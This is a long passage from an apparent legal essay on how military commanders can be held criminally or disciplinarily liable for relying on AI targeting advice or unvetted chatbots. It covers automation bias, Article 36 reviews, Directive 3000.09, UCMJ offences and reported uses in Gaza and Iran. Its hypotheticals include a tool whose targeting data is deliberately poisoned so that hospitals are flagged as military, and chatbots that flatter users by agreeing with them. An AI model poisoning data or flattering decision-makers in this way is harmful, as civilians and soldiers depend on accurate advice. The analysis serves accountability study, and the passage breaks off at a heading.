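The same reasoning applies to a tool that gives advice, but the known fault has to resemble the one that caused the harm. A commander who knows that a tool once mistook a truck for a tank in the desert has not accepted the risk that it will mistake a school for a barracks. If the tool has mislabelled two schools in a month, a commander who approves a strike on a third building relying only on the tool is much closer to accepting that risk. Ordering a second check counts in the commander's favour even if that check is also wrong, because someone who looks for an error has not accepted it. The commander must also have been aware of the warning. An unread report at headquarters may give a commander reason to know of subordinates' crimes,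 but it does not prove that the commander personally foresaw a tool's mistake.

If a commander knows that one in ten of a tool's targets is wrong and approves 50 of them unchecked, the chance of at least one mistake is over 99%. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew civilian deaths would occur "in the ordinary course of events". But by that reasoning, generals who relied on good human analysts would also be guilty, since every long bombing campaign includes mistakes. Corn stresses that the law is concerned with the individual's judgement in launching a particular attack, and the commander could be 90% confident in each of these. The case against the commander is stronger when most of the tool's flags are wrong, as in the town where only 32% of flagged buildings were military. A commander who knew that figure would know that each target was probably civilian. That is still short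 of near certainty, but it would be hard to accept a claim that the commander honestly believed the target was military.

A commander can also become guilty after approving a strike. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) gives the example of a weapon set to attack tanks that goes after a bus full of civilians instead, and asks whether it matters that the operator foresaw the danger and let the attack continue, rather than failing to notice it. On Coco's analysis it does, because a person who has a legal duty to stop an attack, realises that it is unlawful and deliberately does nothing can be guilty by omission. The Protocol's duty to cancel a mistaken strike could apply to a commander who learns in time that the tool was wrong.

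### Automation bias as excuse and as blame

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Coco's 2023 article discusses it together with complacency, which is monitoring a machine less carefully because it usually works. Both can excuse an accused person. Where the crime requires intent or knowledge, a person who trusted the machine too much usually did not know the truth. Where recklessness is enough, that person may never have seen the risk.

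Under a negligence standard, the same overtrust can be the reason for blame, because negligence covers people who should have noticed an unjustified risk and did not. English law compares them with a reasonable person, while the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code requires a "gross deviation" from a reasonable person's care. An officer who approved a target without looking at contrary evidence on the next screen could fail either test, and the software's persuasiveness would be no defence. International criminal law generally does not punish negligent attacks, so this mostly matters under national laws that do, and in military discipline.

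A recklessness standard creates a poor incentive, because learning about a tool's errors can expose a commander to criminal liability. Suppose two commanders approve the same mistaken target on the same tool's advice. One trusts the tool completely, while the other has read about its errors and worries about them but approves anyway because the operation is urgent. If guilt requires at least recklessness, only the second can be guilty, although the first may have been more careless. Coco suggests that legislators consider an offence based on negligence, or even one with no mental element, with lower sentences than for deliberate crimes. Others have also proposed strict liability, though Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, prefer a different approach.

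A negligence standard would not settle every case either. If most trained officers would have trusted the tool in the same position, a court might find that the accused acted reasonably. One reply is that a reasonable person can be more careful than the average one. But if a headquarters expects an officer to approve a target every minute, the fault may lie mainly with whoever designed the job, as the inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns mostly found.

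### Why command responsibility fits software badly

Command responsibility covers crimes by subordinates, but software is not a subordinate and, having no intent, cannot commit a crime. Coco argues that controlling a weapon or an algorithm differs in kind from controlling people. The commander's duty to punish offenders also makes no sense when applied to a program. According to Heller, nearly all scholars on both sides of the autonomous weapons debate accept that the doctrine does not apply between a human commander and a machine, though a few would extend it to that relationship.

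Lack of control is less of an obstacle to criminal guilt for software advice than for autonomous weapons. Coco worries that an autonomous weapon may operate beyond its commander's real-time control. A commander who receives a recommendation can clearly prevent harm by ignoring it or no longer using the tool, but nobody else has committed a crime for which the commander could be held responsible.

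The operators and analysts who use the tool are subordinates, but if they honestly believed it, they probably committed no crime for a superior to prevent or punish, as with the analysts at Minab. Coco runs into this problem when considering whether to hold commanders responsible for operators who trust machines too much.

Suppose a colonel knows that the operators approve every target on the screen without checking it. The colonel's liability depends on why they do so:

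- If they believe that the tool is always right, they probably commit no crime, so the colonel is not liable for failing to stop one. A colonel who personally approved the strikes could still be a direct perpetrator, at least where recklessness is enough, because the colonel knew that nobody had checked the targets.
- If they know that the tool often mistakes civilians for fighters and approve its targets anyway, they may be committing a crime where recklessness is enough. The colonel is then liable for failing to stop them. Under the International Criminal Court's stricter reading, the operators' guilt is doubtful and so is the colonel's.
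- If an operator recognises a civilian on the screen and lets the strike go ahead, that is a war crime on any reading. Once the colonel learns of it, there is a duty to act, including a duty to punish if the strike has already happened.

The doctrine thus works best when the operators know more than the tool's output shows. A colonel who delegated all approvals to operators who trusted the tool might escape criminal liability altogether, even though only the colonel knew that the checking was a sham. Where national law makes dereliction of duty an offence, that would be the more likely charge.

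Heller points out that some apparent gaps are narrower than critics suggest. Command responsibility does not require prosecutors to name the subordinate who committed the crime. In the Orić case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it is enough to show that the culprits belonged to a unit under the superior's control. This would help prosecutors if several operators shared one login and nobody could tell who had approved a target. Heller adds that superiors may have no warning the first time a subordinate commits such a crime, but will find it much harder to plead ignorance the second time. Neither point helps prosecutors if all the operators were honestly mistaken.

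### Ordering, aiding and acting together

Several people may share the blame for a bad recommendation, including the analyst who presented it, the engineer who set up the tool and the officer who told the staff to rely on it. Coco's 2026 article examines the forms of participation that might cover them.

A person is normally guilty of ordering a crime only if someone commits or attempts it. A general who tells the staff to accept every target on a tool's list could therefore argue that the staff committed no crime because they believed the list. This defence is much weaker if, as Kai Ambos and some other scholars hold, ordering is a way of committing a crime through another person. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers committing a crime through another person "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible", so the staff's honest belief would not protect a general who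 knew that the list was full of civilians.

The same provision could cover someone who deceives a commander. An analyst who knowingly lists a hospital as a barracks on the target list uses the commander as an innocent instrument. Coco doubts that the tool itself can be the "other person", because it is not a person, and would treat anyone who deliberately uses software to commit a crime as the direct perpetrator. In one of his scenarios, a cyber specialist secretly corrupts the data behind an enemy's targeting system so that it identifies hospitals and shelters as military targets. The specialist wants civilians to die so that the enemy loses international support. Coco would consider the specialist a direct perpetrator if corrupting the data counts as an attack. An enemy commander deceived by the corrupted data would have made an honest mistake.

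Aiding a crime may be the obvious charge against a developer or supplier. The charge requires an underlying crime, and under the tribunals' case law the help must have had a substantial effect on it, though the help can have come long before and from far away. In customary law, it may be enough that the helper knew what the crime involved. The Rome Statute requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a company that only wants to sell software does not have that purpose.

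Heller seems to overlook that last condition in one of his examples, where an autonomous weapon kills police officers because it cannot tell their uniforms from military ones. The programmer knew about this weakness, but the military officer who activated the weapon did not. Heller says that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting, and that having many people involved may therefore make it easier to find a guilty one. But if the military officer is innocent and the machine cannot commit a crime, it is unclear whose crime the programmer aided. It looks better to charge the programmer with committing the crime through the innocent officer. Even that charge would probably succeed only if recklessness were enough for guilt, since the programmer may not have wanted or expected the deaths.

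Coco's example of joint commission is simpler. A data analyst hides a tool's false positives, an engineer overrides its safeguards and a general authorises the strike, all as part of a common plan. All three are guilty if the plan was virtually certain to lead to a crime and each made an essential contribution. Such a plan is unlikely in an ordinary headquarters, where the engineer may have finished work years earlier and the general may not know about the false positives.

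The Yugoslavia tribunal's extended form of joint criminal enterprise is broader, because it makes members of a criminal plan liable for further crimes that foreseeably result from it. Some scholars hope it could cover a machine's unplanned behaviour. Coco is not persuaded, because someone must still commit the further crime. The doctrine is also absent from the Rome Statute, and its standing in customary law is disputed.

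### Heller and Bo on whether the gap is new

Heller accepts that an unforeseeable machine error can leave nobody guilty, but argues that human error already does the same. If a drone operator genuinely mistakes mourners at a funeral for Taliban fighters, nobody has committed a war crime. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. In his view, a responsibility gap counts against autonomous weapons only if they widen it, which depends on whether they make such mistakes more often than soldiers do.

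This account of current law also applies easily to advice. A commander misled by a chatbot can plead an honest mistake, just as one deceived by an informant can. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo accepts that an accountability gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She thinks that comparing humans with machines is misleading, because armed forces mostly use AI together with people. Programmers decide which signs count as suspicious, people label the training data, and the tool then influences what the analysts see and choose, so an error may have come from all of them. She also points out that there are hardly any statistics on human targeting errors to compare with the machine's.

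Bo draws on work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can blame someone else. The person estimating casualties feels pressure from the commander to produce a low figure, and the commander relies on that figure in good faith. With software involved, they can also blame the software. At the time of her reply, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime involving an AI-enabled targeting system, so Bo looked to aviation, where studies found that responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. She fears that military AI could leave nobody responsible or put the blame on the wrong person. She expects prosecutions to focus more on failures of supervision and on whether the risk was foreseeable.

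In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) agrees that Bo is right to look at people and machines working together, but says that whether decision-support tools improve or distort people's choices is an empirical question. He considers a tool that helps soldiers identify targets more accurately desirable even if it influences them. In his view, automation bias is a problem only when the advice is wrong, and the danger when it is right is that people will ignore it.

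Comparing a staff that uses the tool with the same staff without it would resolve part of the disagreement. This comparison measures the combined effect of people and software, as Bo wants, and still answers Heller's question. However, the statistics on human error are still missing, and the comparison does not settle whether to count mistakes per strike or in total. If a tool errs less often than analysts but proposes far more targets, the responsibility gap per strike shrinks while the number of unpunished civilian deaths may grow.

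Heller's argument is also about whether to ban a type of weapon. The fact that human mistakes go unpunished doesn't justify leaving the law as it is. For autonomous weapons, he says the state must show that the machine complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. If the same burden applies to targeting advice, nobody has met it for an unvetted tool.

### Whether using an unvetted tool shows recklessness

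Using an unvetted tool is not a war crime in itself. At most, it is evidence of the commander's state of mind, much like other failures to take precautions. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can help to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. She considers the failures at Minab so obvious that it would be hard to deny that those responsible intended an unlawful attack or accepted the risk of one. Just Security assumed that everyone had honestly relied on old data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

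The dispute depends on how much a court can infer from carelessness. Recent satellite images show what the planners could have seen but not what they thought, and a planner who never looked at them may have had no doubts. A court could more easily infer doubt if a commander dismissed a warning from the software than if the commander never saw one. Bo notes that targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks, although she thinks AI was probably not the main cause of the Minab strike.

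The table shows how this applies to a tool that has wrongly identified a civilian building as military. The outcomes are estimates, since no court has decided such a case.

| The commander's position | Where recklessness is enough | Where intent or near-certain knowledge is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly assumed that the service had tested the tool | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Knew it was untested and had an independent source confirm the target | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
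| Knew it was untested and relied on it alone despite having time to check | Arguable | Probably not guilty |
| Knew it had mislabelled similar buildings and relied on it alone | Probably guilty | Not guilty unless the error was practically certain |

The hardest case is the commander who knew that the tool was untested and relied on it alone. Knowing that it was untested is not enough to establish guilt, because "untested" can mean that a good tool is awaiting its paperwork or that nobody has tried the software on a map. A rule against using the tool may exist only to stop data leaks, in which case breaking it does not show disregard for civilians. Commanders also rely on untested human sources, and German prosecutors did not treat Colonel Klein as a criminal for believing his informant. Guilt requires further evidence, such as that the commander used only the tool to determine whether a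 building was civilian and passed up an easy check.

Whether a commander who relied on an unvetted tool was reckless depends on how the applicable law defines recklessness. The Red Cross commentary's definition requires only that the person accept the possibility of the harm. A commander who knows that nobody has measured a tool's errors must realise that it could be wrong, so the prosecution has a fairly good case. Coco's more general definition requires the person to foresee a "substantial and unjustified" risk. Under that definition, the commander could reply that nobody knew the error rate and that the tool had seemed reliable in daily use. That defence would be less convincing if the commander had chosen not to run a simple trial.

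A commander who did not know that a tool was unvetted did not consciously take the risk of relying on an unvetted tool. The commander may have seen a staff briefing with no sign that a chatbot had written part of it, or may have assumed that software on an official computer had been vetted. Failing to ask may be negligent, but it is not reckless. A standard on-screen notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is little evidence of recklessness, because it appears whether the question is about a fuel order or a target.

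It would be different if the commander had suspected a problem and told the staff not to say where their information came from. That would look like wilful blindness, or like recklessness if the commander suspected that the targets might be civilian. An analyst who knew that the tool was untested and presented its output as their own analysis could be in more legal trouble than the commander. Where recklessness is enough, the analyst may have committed the crime through a commander who knew nothing about the tool. Proving this would require records of the analyst's questions, the tool's output and what reached the briefing, and shadow use seldom leaves such records.

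## Military rules on approved AI tools, and the penalties for ignoring them

When staff use a chatbot that leaves no records, a prosecutor may never establish what they believed about a target. Proving that they used software their service had not approved can be much easier. Service discipline therefore looks like a more practical way to hold a commander to account than war crimes law. But its usefulness depends on what the rules forbid, and the most detailed American rules concern weapons rather than tools that give advice.

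### What vetting tells a commander

Vetting an AI tool usually involves four kinds of work, which different offices do at different times. Lawyers check whether the law forbids or restricts the intended use. Testers run the tool on cases with known answers. A security official decides whether it may run on a given network with a given kind of data. Whoever approves the tool then sets limits on its use, such as a ban on relying on it alone. A tool can pass one stage and skip the rest, so a commander told only that a tool is "approved" can't tell which checks it has passed.

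| Stage | What it can tell a commander | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Whether the tool's expected use can be lawful, and on what conditions | Whether a particular strike is lawful |
| Test and evaluation | How often a given version was wrong in the test conditions | How it does elsewhere, after an update, or against an enemy trying to fool it |
| Security approval | What data staff may enter, and on which network | Whether any answer is correct |
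| Limits on use | Which tasks the service has accepted the tool for | Whether staff keep to them |

Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the legal review checks a system against the state's legal obligations. Reviewers do not have to judge whether it is efficient, ethical or worth the money, although they need to understand the test results to do their own job. They assess the system's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. A favourable review of a chatbot as a drafting aid would therefore not help a commander who had used it to choose between two buildings.

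A good review can still help commanders by setting conditions for a system's use. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately in bad conditions. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist for commanders. For Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks suspected fighters to their homes, Buchan thinks a review must warn of excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate before each attack. Reviewers could write similar conditions for software that only advises, covering, for example, how old its maps may be and which kinds of building it tends to confuse.

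Buchan doubts that testing can settle everything, because results can mislead when conditions are unfamiliar, when a system keeps learning after the test, or when an enemy tricks it, for example by altering a school bus to look like a military transport. More testing in the wrong conditions does not help. He also worries that developers often cannot explain why a system behaves as it does, so a good record "may be more luck than judgement", though a large and varied test is evidence even without an explanation.

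States usually keep legal reviews secret, so a commander may receive the conditions for using a tool without the reasons for them. The conditions alone can be enough for routine use, but they are less helpful when something unexpected happens and the commander has to decide whether the approval still holds.

### Whether Article 36 covers software that only advises

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is the main treaty rule on vetting. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Protocol does not define those terms, and lawyers disagree about whether they cover decision-support systems.

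Buchan distinguishes three cases:

- A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, and a weapon system includes whatever is integral to it. He counts the whole of Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, because one unbroken chain runs from spotting a rocket to intercepting it.
- A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force".
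- A method of warfare is the general way a force uses a weapon or means, such as high-altitude bombing or attacking with swarms of drones. The detailed tactics of individual units do not count.

Under this definition, a surveillance system needs review if it collects and processes information used in targeting. Buchan concludes that Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? are all means of warfare because they help people identify or find targets, even though people make the final decision. The rule does not cover software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate.

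Trabucco and Larsen consider the question unsettled. They set out four tests by the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, who favours review:

1. Could the system make it harder for the state to comply with the law of armed conflict?
2. Is it integral to military decision-making?
3. Does it provide actionable intelligence, or merely present information?
4. Do its users intend it to contribute to harm on the battlefield, directly or indirectly, and can it do so?

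Trabucco and Larsen reply that Klonowska overlooks procurement. They argue that armed forces already put new systems through a rigorous buying process, that a machine-learning tool would be tested extensively before being fielded, and that a procurement office could add a legal check designed for software that is not a weapon. This is a sensible answer for a system that a ministry buys over several years, but it does not help with a chatbot that a staff officer opens in a browser, or one approved for office work and later used in planning. Trabucco and Larsen also acknowledge that some states have loosened their buying rules to keep pace with AI.

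The contrary reading is that Article 36 covers weapons and little else. Older commentary often treated "means" as another word for weapons. Buchan reports that the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 US Army regulation limited weapon systems to components that directly injure or damage, which a targeting recommendation does not do. The wide reading is also hard to apply, because if handling information used in targeting is enough to require review, a state would have to review its databases and satellite image viewers, and perhaps even a spreadsheet of coordinates. The out-of-date record behind the Minab school strike came from an intelligence database, not from a program that chose targets.

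Klonowska's third test resolves much of that objection, because a spreadsheet only stores conclusions that people have reached, while Gospel produces its own. This makes the wide reading persuasive for software designed to propose targets. It would be odd to require legal review of a gunsight but not of a program that proposes a hundred buildings for bombing. But few states act on the wide reading. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons at all, although more than 170 are parties to the Protocol.

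A general chatbot is harder to classify, because its purpose depends on what someone types. Buchan says that when a state develops surveillance software for the police, the duty begins once the state decides that the software has a military application. By analogy, a chatbot bought for correspondence would need a review when a headquarters decides to use it in targeting. An existing system also counts as new after a material change, and British policy requires a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. One officer's improvised question is probably not a decision by the state to adopt anything, but including the same question in a headquarters' standard procedure looks much more like one.

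Article 36 does not prevent a commander from carrying out the review on the spot. In the Tallinn Manual, a study of the law on cyber operations, most of the experts thought that a legal adviser's opinion could sometimes replace a formal review. Buchan doubts that this works for complex AI, since a field headquarters is unlikely to have the technical knowledge or access to the engineers. The supplier's assurance cannot replace the review either, because the state that acquires a system must do its own.

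The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol and conduct reviews as a matter of policy. The United States denies that Article 36 is customary law. Buchan thinks both states must still review new systems before fielding them, because the Geneva Conventions, which bind both, oblige states to respect and ensure respect for the law of armed conflict. This duty would begin later than the one in Article 36.

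Failing to review a tool is a breach by the state, not a crime by the officer who used it. Whether a review was done matters to the officer mainly as evidence, because an officer who ignored a list of conditions for using the tool has much less of an excuse than one whose service never produced a list.

### American rules: detailed for weapons, loose for advice

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated in January 2023. The updated text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It calls for realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. Anyone who authorises or operates a weapon it covers must do so with appropriate care.

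The directive excludes systems that "are not weapon systems", so it leaves out most advice. It covers weapons that fire only at targets an operator has selected, including software in such a weapon that finds or ranks targets. The directive therefore covers an air defence battery's display but not a separate program that ranks houses for tomorrow's strikes, even though officers may rely on both to the same degree.

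The directive's text may have changed. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The directive had no fixed revision cycle before this, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued for revising the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Anyone judging a later decision has to check which edition was in force when it was made. The memorandum does not tell the Pentagon to extend the directive to advice, though a House bill reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress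 Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* would.

The memorandum does set some requirements for all AI in national security, including AI that gives advice. Agencies must test and validate the systems they adopt. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", while robustness includes performance outside the conditions the system's makers intended. A commander using a tool in an unfamiliar region needs robustness but may have evidence only of reliability. Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify a system its users depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon enforces that, a headquarters is less likely to rely on test results that no longer apply because the model has changed.

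Its accountability clause is narrower than the title suggests. It keeps commanders responsible for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The clause does not mention civilians in a war zone, whose protection depends on the law of armed conflict.

NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing in the intended setting and oversight by trained people. This was probably the closest any American rule came to banning unvetted AI advice. NSPM-11 ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, and either could contain a replacement.

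Suppliers used to impose some limits through their terms of use. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It then took coercive measures against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Neither safeguard concerned advice to a human commander, but under the wider policy a commander can't expect the supplier's contract to rule out an unsuitable task. The policy also doesn't settle which uses are lawful in targeting, where a use may be unlawful because nobody knows how often the tool is wrong.

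The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested uses from drafting letters to analysing drone footage, though mistakes in analysing footage could get people killed. ChatGPT Mil is accredited only for unclassified data, so an analyst who pastes in a classified target folder breaks a security rule even if the answer is excellent. An analyst who asks about a target using unclassified sources, though, may not break any rule.

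Official platforms have one advantage over private accounts for investigators trying to reconstruct a decision, because conversations on government systems are not private. Crispin Burke, a retired Army pilot, warns users of this in his Small Wars Journal article. He also worries about chatbots' tendency to agree with the user, which he thinks is especially dangerous for senior officers surrounded by people reluctant to contradict them. He proposes optional courses with incentives such as promotion points, but optional training would leave it unclear whether an officer who had skipped the course should have known better.

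### Britain, Australia and Denmark

The UK Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI across the armed forces and the ministry, whether or not a weapon is involved, so it covers planning assistants. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and riskier projects need higher-level approval.

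JSP 936 puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Under the "understanding" principle, people who work with a system should know enough about it for their role, which comes close to requiring commanders to ask what a tool is good at. But the publication is aimed mainly at those who commission, build and field AI. A major who consults an outside chatbot during an exercise is more likely to break a local order on computer use than JSP 936.

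Australia's 2024 guide to legal reviews extends review of autonomous weapons from first idea to use in service. Buchan considers this more than Article 36 requires, since only material changes make a system new. Continuing review clearly has merits for software that changes every few months, but the passage covers autonomous weapons, not tools that give advice. Australian reviewers can also approve something as generally lawful while listing "employment considerations" that a commander can use directly.

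Denmark's military manual requires review of weapons, weapon systems and delivery systems. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that the Danish forces apply the European Union's assessment list for trustworthy AI to AI used in headquarters. The Danish Army's own project is mainly meant to produce orders faster for brigades and battalions, not to find targets. Under Buchan's test, much of that software might need no Article 36 review, and its mistakes could harm Danish soldiers first.

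### Punishment without proof of a war crime

Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the American military's criminal code, contains three offences that could apply to the use of an unvetted AI tool. The Manual for Courts-Martial lists what a prosecutor must prove for each.

| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove | Maximum confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Violating a lawful general order or regulation | The order was in effect, the accused had a duty to obey it and did not | 2 years |
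| Disobeying another lawful order | The same, and that the accused knew of the order | 6 months |
| Dereliction of duty through neglect | The accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and neglected it | 3 months, or 18 if death or serious injury resulted |

None of these offences requires a civilian death, an unlawful attack or intent to harm anyone. Suppose a theatre commander issues a general order that staff may use only listed software in target folders. A colonel who uses an unlisted chatbot has broken the order, even if the chatbot was right and the target was an ammunition dump. Not knowing about a general order is no defence.

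A commander can be guilty of dereliction through neglect even if no rule mentions AI. The duty can come from a treaty, statute, regulation, order, standard procedure or the custom of the service, so a duty to check a target against recent imagery would be enough. The prosecutor must then show that the accused took less care than a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the circumstances. International criminal law mostly lacks this negligence standard, which covers a commander who trusted a tool completely and never foresaw a mistake. Ineptitude alone is not dereliction, though, so an officer who tried hard but misunderstood the tool may have a defence.

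The weakness of prosecuting a commander for using an unapproved tool is that the rule broken may have little to do with the harm. If a commander bombs a clinic on the advice of a tool banned to prevent data leaks, a conviction for breaking the ban punishes only the security lapse. For the longer sentence for neglect, the prosecutor must show that the neglect resulted in the death. If an approved tool or a competent analyst would have made the same mistake from the same old map, the defence has a good argument that the choice of software made no difference. In that case, failure to check the map would be the better charge.

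Under the Manual, regulations that give only general guidelines or advice may not be enforceable as general orders. Exhortations to use AI responsibly fall into that group, as would much of NSPM-11, which is addressed to heads of agencies. A service that wants to punish misuse has to write a specific prohibition and address it to the people using the software.

A superior's authorisation can defeat a charge of disobedience. If the theatre commander had power to make exceptions and told the colonel to use the chatbot, the colonel did not disobey. A superior cannot normally waive a regulation issued at a higher level, unless the regulation allows it. If the superior lacked that power, the colonel can still plead obedience to orders, which is a defence unless the accused knew that the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. An instruction to use a particular program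 is rarely obviously unlawful. Whoever granted the improper exception is then to blame for it.

A superior's authorisation of an AI tool leaves a commander's other duties in place. Permission to summarise reports with a chatbot does not extend to identifying targets with it, and a commander permitted to use it to suggest targets must still verify them. A colonel who had time to look at new imagery and did not bother could still be derelict. The colonel's defence becomes much stronger if the superior also set a pace that made checking impossible, or told staff that the tool's output counted as verification. A prosecutor would then have to look at the superior, who might have relied on a favourable test report. Each person may have acted with reasonable care on what the last one had told them, in which case nobody is guilty of neglect.

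British service law has similar offences. Under the Armed Forces Act 2006, it is an offence to perform a duty negligently, or to contravene a standing order that the accused knew of or could reasonably be expected to know of. Each offence carries up to two years' imprisonment. In both countries, administrative measures like those that followed the Kunduz hospital attack require far less proof.

### When the plan kills the commander's own soldiers

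The rules on verifying targets do little to protect a commander's own troops. Soldiers could die if a commander follows a planning tool's route down a road that an analyst would have known was mined, or its plan puts two friendly units in the same valley without either unit knowing. Neglect is still punishable when no civilian is involved, since the longer sentence under Article 92 applies to the death of any person other than the accused. Whether the soldiers' families can sue for negligence depends heavily on the country.

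In Britain, a statute barred most such claims until 1987. Courts then developed combat immunity, under which nobody owes a duty of care during fighting. In *Mulcahy v Ministry of Defence* (1996), a soldier lost some of his hearing in the Gulf War when his gun commander had a howitzer fired while the soldier was in front of it. The Court of Appeal held that he could not sue, because one soldier owes another no duty of care in battle.

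The Supreme Court limited combat immunity in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013). One group of claims arose after a British Challenger tank fired on another in Iraq in 2003, killing two of its crew. These claimants blamed the ministry rather than the soldiers who fired, arguing that it should have fitted equipment for recognising friendly vehicles and given better training before the war. Another claim concerned a soldier killed by a roadside bomb in a lightly armoured Land Rover. By four votes to three, the judges allowed the negligence claims to proceed, without deciding whether the ministry had been negligent. Lord Hope, for the majority, held that the immunity should be interpreted narrowly and should not cover planning and preparation far from the fighting. He also warned against imposing unrealistic or excessively burdensome duties on the armed forces. The dissenting judges feared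 that courts would second-guess military decisions.

A claim about an AI tool would resemble the Challenger claims fairly closely. The claimant would argue that the ministry supplied planning software without testing whether it kept track of friendly units, or without training staff to check, and that it made those choices in an office months before anyone was under fire. A claim about a captain who consulted the software during an ambush would probably fail. It is unclear from *Smith* how a court would treat the case in between, where a headquarters used the software to draw up a movement plan the night before.

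The ministry might still be liable if an officer used a tool it had forbidden. English law often holds employers responsible for work their employees do in a prohibited way, as long as it is still part of the job. The family would have to prove that the tool's mistake caused the death, which is difficult if several people edited the plan afterwards. A 2021 Act also generally bars claims over deaths and injuries in overseas operations after six years.

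American families face a much higher barrier. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the government is not liable under the Federal Tort Claims Act for injuries to service members that "arise out of or are in the course of activity incident to service". The soldier in *Feres* died in a barracks fire in New York state, so the bar does not depend on combat. It would also apply if soldiers died on a training exercise in Texas because of a planning tool. Congress has since allowed administrative claims for some medical malpractice, but not for operational mistakes. The Act separately excludes claims that arise abroad or from combatant activities in wartime, so overturning *Feres* would not open the courts to most battlefield cases.

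Families of service members who die receive death benefits without having to prove fault. This is quicker and more certain than a lawsuit, but it produces no finding about the tool. Families might also sue the company that made it. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor can defend against design-defect claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A commercial chatbot sold with few changes may not qualify, because the government specified so little of its design. The company could still argue that it never designed the chatbot to route convoys.

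With the courts mostly closed, pressure to protect American troops tends to come from Congress. In June 2026, US Senator Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risk to service members if a revised Directive 3000.09 shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). He also asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire from autonomous or AI-enabled systems. The 2023 directive would not cover a planning tool that put two units in the same valley, however thoroughly the Pentagon tested the units' weapons.

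## Reported uses of AI advice in headquarters, Gaza and Iran

No armed force appears to have publicly punished an officer for relying on AI advice, so nobody has seen how the rules on unvetted tools work in a serious case. Public accounts of real use come from a general's remarks, interviews with anonymous officers, one sworn statement and leaks from a military investigation the Pentagon has not published. Most of these sources had some reason to stress one part of the story.

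### A general and his chatbot

In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, then leading the Eighth Army, the US Army's headquarters in South Korea, told reporters at an Army conference in Washington that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately". He said he wanted to make better decisions at the right time and had been asking the chatbot to help him build models for making them. These decisions affected his organisation and its readiness, and he did not describe asking the chatbot what to attack.

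Reporters generally took "Chat" to mean ChatGPT, but Taylor's words could also refer to one of the military's own chatbots, such as CamoGPT. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform did not open until two months later, so if he was using the public version of ChatGPT, it was an unvetted tool. If he was using a military chatbot, someone had approved the software, though probably not for helping generals improve their judgement.

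Only Taylor checked the chatbot's answers, whereas several people would have reviewed a paper from his staff. Nobody has reported any harm, so there was nothing to investigate. The episode mostly shows that a senior officer thought the habit ordinary enough to mention to the press, but it does not show whether the chatbot ever changed his mind.

Other cases came closer to operations. The analyst whose chatbot was wrong about a Chinese vessel's cargo was assessing another country's activities. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) also cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude in the raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. The public does not know whether Claude summarised documents for the raid or helped to plan it, and a commander's responsibility for checking its work would differ greatly between the two.

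### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

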